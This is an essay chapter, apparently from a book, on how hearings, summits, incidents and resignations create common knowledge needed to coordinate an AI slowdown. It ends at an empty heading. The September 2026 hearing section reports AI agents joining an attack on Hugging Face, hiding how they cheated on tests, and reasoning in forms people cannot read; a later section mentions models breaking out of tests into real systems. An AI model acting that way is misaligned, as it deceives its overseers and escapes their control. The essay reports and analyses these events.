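A legislative hearing has some advantages over an open letter. Witnesses often speak under oath, and their answers go on record, so anyone can quote them later. The legislators sit along a curved desk, where they can see both the witness and one another's reactions. If a senator looks alarmed, the colleagues whose votes she will need can see it.

The advantages are smaller in practice. Many senators arrive for their own few minutes of questions and then leave. The television audience is also limited, even for the most famous hearings. Nielsen counted 19.5 million viewers when former FBI director James Comey testified in June 2017 and about 20 million for the first prime-time hearing on the January 6 attack in 2022, each around 6 percent of Americans. The networks replaced their normal programs for those two hearings but not for the AI hearings of 2023 to 2025, so most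 people who knew about the AI hearings had probably seen a clip or a headline.

The best-known scientific warning to Congress shows that a hearing can reach a wide audience. On June 23, 1988, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent confident that the world was getting warmer and that the warming was not a natural fluctuation. He told reporters afterward that it was time to "stop waffling." The New York Times put the story on its front page the next day.

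Hansen had given the same committee a similar warning in November 1987, and hardly anyone had noticed. When he testified again, Washington was close to 100 degrees and a drought was ruining crops across the Midwest. Viewers had felt the heat themselves and knew that everyone else had too, and Hansen's testimony seemed to explain it.

Awareness of the greenhouse effect rose quickly. In a 2007 review of twenty years of polls, Matthew Nisbet and Teresa Myers found that 39 percent of Americans had heard or read about it in 1986, 58 percent by September 1988, and 74 percent by 1990. The heat, the drought and the news coverage that followed account for part of this rise, so nobody can say how much was due to the Senate hearing. But in Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who worried a great deal about the greenhouse effect fell from 35 percent in 1989 to 24 percent in 1997.

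Policy changed much less. That August, George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect." In 1992 his administration joined a climate treaty that had no binding limits on emissions. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would bind the United States without also binding developing countries. Annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now over 60 percent higher than when Hansen spoke.

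Part of the trouble was that people interpreted the testimony differently. Many climate scientists agreed that the world was warming but thought Hansen was too confident in blaming the greenhouse effect, and companies that sold or used fossil fuels spent years encouraging doubt. More fundamentally, cutting emissions is largely a free-rider problem. Each country gains from burning cheap fuel whatever the others do, and even a widely watched hearing can't change that.

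### From licenses to a race

*Congress hates Big Tech — but it still seems optimistic about AI* recounts that Blumenthal opened the May 2023 hearing with a recording of his own voice that a machine had generated from his past speeches. This was a good way to show everyone in the room the same thing at once. Altman then proposed an American or global agency that would license powerful AI systems and could revoke licenses. Senators from both parties heard the head of a leading company ask them to regulate it.

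Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and told the Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies release a model would be "disastrous." *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* compares this with his earlier position and quotes a commentator's guess that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a changed mood. The committee had called the hearing to discuss "winning the AI race." Its chairman, Ted Cruz, said afterward that losing that race to China would be "catastrophic," according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

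Anyone can look up both sets of answers, but being on record did not hold Altman to the first. If the commentator guessed correctly, Altman judged what his listeners were ready to support before he spoke, as one would expect from Chwe's theory. A later hearing can publicly undo an expectation that an earlier one created. A senator who had been prepared to back licensing in 2023 could now see that the industry's most prominent advocate for it no longer supported it, and that her colleagues could see this too.

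Loss of control came up at a 2025 congressional hearing where Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke alongside Mark Beall, who warned of a race of "humanity against time." *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing, credits Clark with many helpful answers but criticizes him for repeatedly pulling back and stressing lesser concerns. The members learned that Anthropic was worried, but not how worried. An insider who holds back like this may be waiting to see how much his audience will accept, while the audience waits for him to speak more openly.

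### Who gets to call a hearing

A committee's chair picks the subject of a hearing and most of the witnesses, and so has some of the power that Chwe attributes to rulers, who can decide what their subjects will see together. On March 3, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Less Hype, More Help." Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* describes this as a deliberate attempt to turn the debate away from doomsday scenarios and toward health care, manufacturing and robots. *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the committee's June hearing on AI was titled "AI and the American Dream." Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, used the hearing to argue that Congress could "no longer be a bystander."

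The minority party can ask questions but can't call a hearing. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, House Democrats sent the company 23 questions and asked for its executives to testify under oath. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that only the Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen. Written answers might contain the same facts as sworn testimony, but members wouldn't see one another read them.

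Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16, with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack (Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, describes the plan). Meeting in private doesn't necessarily weaken common knowledge. The senators in the room would know exactly who else had come, and they could admit to doubts that they would hide from a camera. For a group of a hundred people who have to vote together, this may work better than a broadcast. But voters don't see the briefing, and a senator who fears her own party's supporters more than her colleagues needs to know that those supporters have heard the warning too.

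By then most members of Congress must have known about the issue. The chief executives had just endorsed Amodei's call to pace the frontier, and two senators from opposite parties, Josh Hawley and Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found no agreement on what to do. OpenAI favored a bill under negotiation in the Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups thought it would let the industry regulate itself. The members resembled the Ghanaians who want a common national language but prefer different ones. They could all know that the others wanted a law but still not expect them to vote for the same one.

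### The "Rogue AI" hearing

On September 30, the day after President Trump hosted the companies at the White House to sign their voluntary accord, a Senate subcommittee led by Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes what was probably the Senate's most direct discussion of AI risk up to then. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, testified that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that agents had spent days trying to hide how they had cheated on their tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, called such incidents "our warning shots." Hawley said Altman had declined to appear.

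Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and they could not fully follow its reasoning. Something close to Eric Schmidt's signal for unplugging AI agents had therefore occurred a year earlier, but it had not worked as an alarm because no one had agreed to act on it.

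The senators mostly accepted that the agents were dangerous, but they drew different conclusions. Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems cause. Joni Ernst objected to slowing down, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." The 95 senators who voted in 1997 had reasoned similarly about developing countries. Gallego questioned her premise, since a government that tightly controls the internet seems unlikely to let AI agents operate unchecked in its economy. Ernst and Gallego disagreed about what China would do. Public events are supposed to settle expectations of this kind, but the people who could have settled this one were in Beijing.

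Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more specific proposal to the subcommittee. He cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting the share to, for example, 10 percent. In Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he also offered a test of the executives' sincerity. Amodei, Altman and Musk had agreed on the need to pace the frontier but had not meaningfully done it. If they did, he said, people would see progress toward automated AI research slow down at their companies and would know that the talk was not "safetywashing," or insincere concern for safety. A company could follow his proposal without guessing what its rivals meant by "pace," provided somebody could check the figures.

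Liu's account of the hearing includes five senators. A bill usually needs sixty votes to pass the Senate, so a supporter at the hearing still had to guess about most of the senators whose votes she needed. They could watch the recording, but she had little way of knowing who had.

On October 5, former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind testified to the New York City Council. One of them, Jacob Coxon, said that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). At the same hearing, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta stressed their focus on safety. But they couldn't say how large the risk was (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*).

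Hearing both groups on the same day let the council compare them, and it may have helped members see which of their colleagues wanted city rules. It did less to address the problem the witnesses described, because a city can regulate how AI is used within its borders but has little power over how fast companies in California train their models.

### Three hours on chips

*Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress* (Wang, 2026) describes Huang's appearance before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, as a blockbuster with a famous witness.

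Still, the hearing shows what publicity can do when the other conditions are in place. Nvidia had long denied that anyone was smuggling its most advanced chips into China. At the hearing, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had never publicly acknowledged this before. Two days earlier, he had answered questions from a House committee behind closed doors for 11 hours. Its members had issued a summary but not the transcript, so outsiders could only guess what he had conceded. The Senate hearing was public, so each senator could be sure that the others knew about his admission.

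Members of both parties also drew much the same conclusion. "That door must be locked," said the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, about chips going to China, and Warren, a Democrat, attacked Huang too. The committee could also use subpoenas, a small step that every member understood and knew how to vote for. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report calls to subpoena Nvidia's board, and the committee authorized a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17.

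Nvidia also used the hearing to promote its image, saying in a statement afterward that the hearing demonstrated a "broad commitment to partner with government." Senators who had just told Huang that they didn't believe him are unlikely to have agreed.

The committee titled the hearing "Protecting America's AI Advantage," and its members treated advanced AI as a field in which the United States must stay ahead. None of this concerned the danger that AI systems might escape human control.

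In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott opens by saying that "our national security was jeopardized." A viewer could come away more certain that the whole Senate wants to win an AI race and less hopeful that any senator would vote to slow down.

The hearing could still matter indirectly for a slowdown. If Amodei is right that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese companies, keeping chips out of China would give the American companies more time to slow down, though they would still have to trust one another enough to use it.

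## International AI summits and declarations

On November 1, 2023, China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, shared a stage at Bletchley Park in England. Each heard the other call for countries to work together on the dangers of AI. The two officials could also watch each other and ask questions in person, an opportunity that senators in Washington usually lack when they argue about what China will do.

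### Why a small group is easier

A summit brings together a few dozen governments and companies whose representatives know one another by name. Their staff negotiate the text line by line beforehand, so each delegation knows that the others have read it. If each of the 29 parties at Bletchley was 99.9 percent likely to know what the declaration contained, any one of them could be about 97 percent sure that all the others knew. With the same odds, about a thousand of a broadcast's million viewers would miss the point, and no viewer could tell which ones. Ministers can also phone one another to check how they understood a sentence.

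A summit can help governments coordinate even if few citizens notice it. For governments to test AI models in the same way or warn one another about accidents, perhaps only a few hundred officials and engineers have to know the plan and expect the others to follow it. Public indifference may even help, because leaders can concede a point without looking weak to their voters. A treaty is harder because it also depends on legislators who didn't attend the summit.

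The relevant group may be smaller than the full list of summit participants. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the United States and China together control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A plan to slow down the most advanced AI therefore needs the agreement of those two governments and a handful of companies, even if eighty other countries sign it.

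Governments also lose what their officials learned about one another at a summit when those officials leave office. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, hosted the Bletchley summit, and Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States on its second day. By the Paris summit of February 2025, both had lost elections. Their successors inherited the declaration without having agreed to it in front of each other.

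### From safety to adoption

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Both the United States and China signed. Neither had to promise much, but each could now assume that the other's officials were willing to give this warning in public.

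On the second day, a smaller group discussed how governments and companies could test models for safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not China. Chinese officials and everyone else could tell that China had joined the general warning but not the practical discussion.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced separate texts for leaders, ministers and companies. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement (Australian Department of Industry, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). China's government signed neither, but a Chinese company, Zhipu, was one of 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, along with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic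 and Microsoft (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names most of them). The companies promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each company now knew that its main rivals had publicly accepted the same condition.

In February 2025 France renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and the summit's statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience he had come "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety (quoted by Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). President Emmanuel Macron had spent the previous day promoting France's AI industry. Dozens of countries, including China, signed the statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

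By the time of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the focus had shifted to adoption and investment. India's electronics minister said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in the country over two years, and Nolan reports that some policymakers thought the event felt like a trade fair. Eighty-six countries, including the United States, China and Britain, and two international organizations endorsed the summit's declaration when it came out. Later endorsements brought the total to 91.

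At Bletchley, governments agreed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks and of actions to address them is especially urgent." In New Delhi, they instead agreed that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important." *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) does not contain the words "risk" or "safety."

| Meeting | Who signed the main text | Notable absences | Declared subject |
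|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley,** November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None of the leading AI powers | Safety of the most advanced AI |
| **Seoul,** May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders), 27 and the EU (ministers), 16 companies | China's government | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| **Paris,** February 2025 | Dozens of countries | United States, Britain | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
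| **New Delhi,** February 2026 | 86 countries and two organizations at first | None of the leading AI powers | Access, adoption and growth |
| **Paris Call,** November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies at first | United States, China, Google, Meta | Safety and security |

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in New Delhi had discussed loss of control and other risks "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever," but that none of this reached the official outcome. A delegate could leave knowing that the people she had spoken to were worried, but not whether the other delegations were. If the delegates had all heard these worries together in the main hall, their concern could have become common knowledge.

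### Missing names

Observers can learn more from a government's absence from a public list of signatories than from its signature. Suppose a diplomat thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain government would accept outside limits on its AI companies. If it would, the chance that it will sign a mild declaration is 98 percent. If it wouldn't, the chance is still 80 percent, because signing has few drawbacks. Its signature then raises her estimate only from 50 to 55 percent, while its refusal lowers her estimate to 9 percent.

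The 2025 Paris summit made a disagreement common knowledge. Before the summit, a European official might have hoped that the new American administration would go along with some international rules. Afterward, she and every official she might have tried to recruit knew that the administration opposed such rules. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) describes a "widening three-way rift" over the technology. An AI company deciding whether to hold back would also have had less reason to expect American law to restrain its rivals.

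The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, but for different reasons. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reports that Vance objected to "excessive regulation," while a spokesman for the British prime minister complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Britain's objection was at least partly that the declaration was too weak. Someone who saw only the list of signatories could easily have concluded that the two governments agreed.

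France later had the same trouble. On September 21, 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human control of the most advanced AI, and Le Monde Informatique mentioned France's absence in the headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later Macron hosted his own declaration on AI safety, so France's absence was probably not due to indifference to the subject.

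Hosts can avoid such embarrassment by weakening the text until everyone will sign it. This may have happened in New Delhi, where the United States endorsed a declaration a year after refusing one. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitments. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected centralized oversight of AI at the same summit. The other governments learned roughly what kind of text the United States would accept, but not that the United States would do anything differently.

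A refusal to join can also help the governments that remain, much as the Nigerian debate over a Sharia court helped each side find its allies. Governments that know the United States won't join can stop waiting for it and work out what they can do without it.

### Signing without agreeing

Diplomats often choose words that each side can interpret in its own way. The Bletchley signatories promised to act "as appropriate" and to classify risks, "where appropriate," according to national circumstances and laws. A government could sign this whether it planned to make companies submit their models for testing or to leave testing to the companies.

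Governments that disagree about regulation can still both endorse "trustworthy" AI. In Paris, Macron said that AI needed regulation to be trustworthy, while Vance warned against heavy regulation and wanted AI to be free from ideological bias. A year later, both of their governments endorsed "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI in New Delhi. Everyone knew that both had signed, but nobody could infer that they would treat a dangerous model the same way.

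The loss of confidence can be large. Suppose one government is certain that another has signed a promise and will keep it, but thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that they both understand the promise the same way. It can then be only 50 percent sure that the other will do what it expects. In the coordination table, Alpha needed 60 percent confidence before slowing down.

Vague wording can keep rivals talking until they are ready to agree on something definite, and the Bletchley signatories at least arranged to meet again. But rivals may not discover that they read the text differently until a crisis forces them to act, and each may then think the other has broken its word.

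### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 9, 2026, is a narrower and more definite declaration. Around 50 people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, joined the discussions, many by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed, along with ten companies. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but neither the United States nor China signed.

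Macron posted afterward that he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities: independent evaluation, sharing alerts about serious incidents, and holding developers responsible. Readers could check this claim against the published list. Bessent had attended the meeting, but his government had made no commitments.

Google and Meta's absence from the list of Paris signatories doesn't mean that they reject every promise about safety, since both had signed the Seoul commitments and, six weeks before Paris, President Trump's voluntary accord at the White House. They may have disliked the text, or preferred not to sign something that the US government hadn't signed. A rival deciding whether to slow down would want to know the reason but couldn't learn it from the list.

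The signatories went into more detail about loss of control than governments had in New Delhi. Developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, including models in training or used only inside the company. Policymakers promised whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns. Other passages, as published in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), are much looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices." The parties' commitments on warning one another about incidents include exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

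A promise to build an off switch is more specific than a promise to develop AI responsibly, because a company knows what building one involves. But the signatories didn't agree on a level of risk at which a company must use the switch. If a model misbehaved, OpenAI would know that Anthropic was able to turn off its own models, but not whether Anthropic would do so.

Even the list of signatories was unclear. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the six governments and ten companies, and describes the declaration as still open to new endorsements. The Dutch version, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but leaves out one of the companies, Sakana AI. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from Macron's office, and the Dutch version both include "verification" among the areas where participants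 wanted immediate results, but the Canadian version doesn't. The omission matters because verification is how the parties would find out whether the others were keeping their promises.

### A year to write a framework

Speaking to reporters on November 23 at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a worldwide framework for managing AI risks. He also wanted independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that he suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight.

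Guterres had already described the coordination problem in September, when he said at a press conference that voluntary pauses that were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied would not solve it (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The day after the Barbados summit, he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify their risks. He also pointed to a new UN scientific panel that gives all countries the same evidence (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Shared evidence would let governments know which facts the others had seen, even if they drew different conclusions.

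A deadline can help governments coordinate, as Monday evening helped the protesters in Leipzig, but only if each government expects the others to meet it. Guterres's call made his wishes widely known, but not those of the UN's 193 members. Four days earlier, President Trump had told foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation. Guterres's term also ends on December 31, 2026, so someone else will have to hold governments to the date.

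The Barbados summit showed how easily such a meeting can take on other aims. Mia Mottley, the country's prime minister, said participants wanted an international initiative to keep the most advanced AI under human control. But Xinhua describes the summit's formal call to action mainly as a request for more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. Those countries have good reason to want that investment, and they have much less control over whether American and Chinese companies slow down.

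### Distraction or groundwork

Some critics think summits do harm by taking the place of laws. Geoff Mulgan, a former head of policy for the British prime minister Tony Blair, calls the Bletchley summit "a prime example" of distraction. In *The AI distraction machine* (2026), he argues that AI companies support low-impact safety projects, nearly always as an alternative to legislation, and that these projects draw talented people away from writing enforceable rules. He accepts that the safety institute Britain launched around the time of the summit does important work, but thinks it covers only a tiny fraction of the risks. He also says the first warnings about Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models came from Amazon rather than from a safety institute.

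Chwe's theory suggests another way a summit could distract people. When 28 governments announce that they are working on AI safety, a legislator may conclude that someone else is dealing with it and expect her colleagues to think so too. Each legislator then has less reason to push for a law, just as each student in the smoky room had less reason to act because the others looked calm.

Mulgan's own examples weaken the charge somewhat. He credits China with increasingly elaborate AI laws and notes that the EU began to implement its AI Act in 2024. Both had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which didn't stop them from legislating. His argument fits the United States better, though the companies' lobbying there, which he also describes, may by itself explain the lack of legislation.

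In a statement to Parliament, the British government defended the summits by listing what they had produced: the world's first AI safety institute, a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, and safety policies that the government had encouraged companies to publish. The institute still tests models, and Bengio's group delivered its full report in January 2025. The tests and the report help with shared interpretation, because officials in different countries can discuss the same results and the same summary of the evidence. But both the institute and the international network it belongs to have since dropped the word "safety" from their names.

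The promises companies made in Seoul are easier to check, because one had a deadline. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* explains that companies that hadn't yet published frameworks for measuring their models' risks were to do so before the Paris summit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in March 2025, the month after that summit. Ten of them were among the sixteen original signatories, and xAI's policy was only a draft. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the summit, which suggests that a deadline everyone knew about put pressure on them. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among the six original signatories that METR did not count.

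Publishing a framework is easy, but outsiders cannot readily check whether a company keeps its promise not to develop or deploy a system whose risks are too high, because each company decides what counts as too high. In Seoul, governments planned to develop proposals on severe risks with the companies in time for the Paris summit, so they could work toward shared thresholds. Two and a half years later, the signatories of the Paris Call still had no shared thresholds.

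Outsiders can still use a published promise to put pressure on a company. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The lawmakers couldn't penalize the company, but they could embarrass it by citing a text that its rivals had also signed.

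## AI incidents, resignations and published findings

Unlike a summit, whose host chooses the date, guests and wording, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unplanned, yet it changed the American nuclear industry within months. In 1983 a television film about nuclear war drew one of the largest audiences in American history, but researchers who questioned people before and after it found that their opinions had hardly changed.

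### An accident and a film

On Wednesday, March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open in a reactor near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. For days, officials gave conflicting accounts of the danger, including whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. On Friday the governor advised the few thousand pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left.

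The television networks reported on the Three Mile Island plant night after night, so a viewer in Oregon could assume that most of the country was following the same story. She could also guess how other people understood it, because *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear plant whose owners hide its faults, had opened twelve days before the accident.

In 1976, 40 percent of Americans told Gallup that nuclear plants should cut back operations until stricter rules were in force. In April 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, 66 percent said so. At least 65,000 people demonstrated in Washington that May. The federal regulator stopped issuing operating licenses for most of a year and tightened its rules on training and emergency planning.

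The companies' own response fits Chwe's theory best. By the end of 1979 they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every company that owned a reactor. Spending on safety was therefore worth more to each company if the others were careful too, much as in the weak-link game, where the lowest choice determines everyone's payoff. Rees also describes meetings where the institute's president showed the chief executives every plant's latest grade. An executive whose plant had a bad grade knew that all his peers had just seen it. The regulator and the insurers also pressed the companies, so embarrassment was only one of their reasons to improve.

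The Three Mile Island accident did less to end reactor construction than people often think. Costs were already rising and demand for electricity was slowing, and American utilities eventually canceled virtually every reactor they had ordered after 1973. They also finished dozens that were under construction when the accident happened.

ABC broadcast the film *The Day After* on Sunday, November 20, 1983. About 100 million people, in nearly half of American homes, watched missiles destroy Kansas City and survivors sicken from radiation in nearby Lawrence. Viewers had every reason to know that many others were watching, because ABC had sent out viewers' guides, schools and churches had organized discussions, and newspapers had argued about the film for weeks. Immediately afterward, Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC to defend the government's policy.

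William Adams and his colleagues at George Washington University telephoned people before and after the broadcast. They found almost no change in opinions on defense or in how likely people thought a nuclear war was. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman published another before-and-after study in 1985, and found that the broadcast affected how much people thought about nuclear war more than which policies they supported.

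One explanation is that the film created very little new common knowledge. Up to a million people had marched against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982, so few Americans can have doubted that others were frightened. The film also didn't suggest anything for viewers to do. But the surveys mainly asked people about their own opinions, so they could have missed a change in what viewers thought one another's opinions were.

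President Ronald Reagan had watched the film privately at Camp David in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed." In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. Nobody can say how much the film contributed, since Reagan was also dealing with a new Soviet leader. But a president can open negotiations without knowing what 100 million other viewers think.

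### A resignation in September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on the social media site X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had worked there for four months, having previously done research at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade."

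Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that two of his former colleagues backed him the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to keep AI systems' goals in line with human ones, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He personally put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." According to Gaydio, Hubinger also said that the risk from present models was low, which many headlines left out. He didn't explain how he thought extinction might happen (GDN Online).

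Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier resignations or group statements since 2023 with much the same message as Coxon's post. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, and Fortune (2026) put it at over 150 million on September 10.

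X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so these figures can include the same person more than once. The Associated Press nevertheless wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million *people* overnight (Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). For common knowledge, the reporting of the number may have mattered more than its accuracy. The first people who see a post learn very little from its view counter. But on September 9, PBS News Hour opened with the story and reported that the post had more than 70 million views. Anyone watching who had read the post alone the night before now knew that it was national news, and so did everyone else watching.

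Among AI researchers, the post probably came close to being common knowledge. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) mentions a flood of messages inside the company. If many of them went to shared channels, employees could watch one another react. Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible phrases for the press and express fear in private. He was describing mutual knowledge that people avoid acknowledging, like that of the accountant's colleagues, who knew she was a lesbian and acted as if they didn't. After Hubinger and Marks confirmed his account under their own names, nobody at the company could easily keep pretending not to know.

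### Why this one spread

Lichtenberg's first explanation is that the public was ready. Opposition to AI data centers had become a majority view in February and March 2026. By September, 77 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that summer that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. People who distrusted the companies already had a way to interpret Coxon's post, as Americans in the hot summer of 1988 had a way to interpret James Hansen's testimony on global warming.

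His second explanation involves luck. The scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, and it can start because of something as minor as who shares a post first. If this is what happened, the 150 million views are no evidence that Coxon was more right than Leike. They are also weak evidence of how many people agreed with him, because people also share posts that amuse or annoy them. Someone who treats the view count as a measure of support may overestimate how many allies she has.

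If the resignation spread widely because the audience was ready, another in the same climate should too. If it spread more because of luck, the next one could easily pass unnoticed, and a researcher who gave up her job to warn the public would be taking a much larger risk.

### What people made of it

The common interpretation that Chwe's account requires lasted less than a day outside the industry. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people widely took Hubinger's post as either a public relations disaster or calculated fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Marketing is a poor explanation for Coxon's post, since a company gains little when an employee quits and calls it irresponsible. It fits Hubinger's post somewhat better, though saying that Anthropic has no plan for controlling its future products is unlikely to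 attract investors.

Critics from different political camps rejected the alarm for different reasons. In *The Birth of a Panic*, published in the conservative outlet PJ Media, Thorne (2026) wrote that someone had orchestrated it. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) wrote that the press's obsession with doomsday distracted from the deadlier problem that American regulators no longer function. *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, in Talking Points Memo, accepted that the risks might be real and agreed that safety should come first. But the writer found that most of the footnotes in a RAND Corporation report on the subject led to the same small circle of thinkers, whose judgment he didn't trust, and he could find nobody else to rely on.

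People's everyday experience with AI also made the warning hard to interpret. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts an office manager, who uses AI as a better search engine, with an Anthropic employee who spends all day with models that the public won't see for weeks. Both may read the same sentence about extinction, but the manager has much less reason to believe it.

Public First polled 2,064 American adults for POLITICO between September 13 and 15, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). About half thought the AI leaders issuing warnings believed their own warnings. A worried voter who knew this could be only about 50 percent sure that a stranger thought the warnings were sincere, even if she was certain the stranger had heard them.

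### What followed

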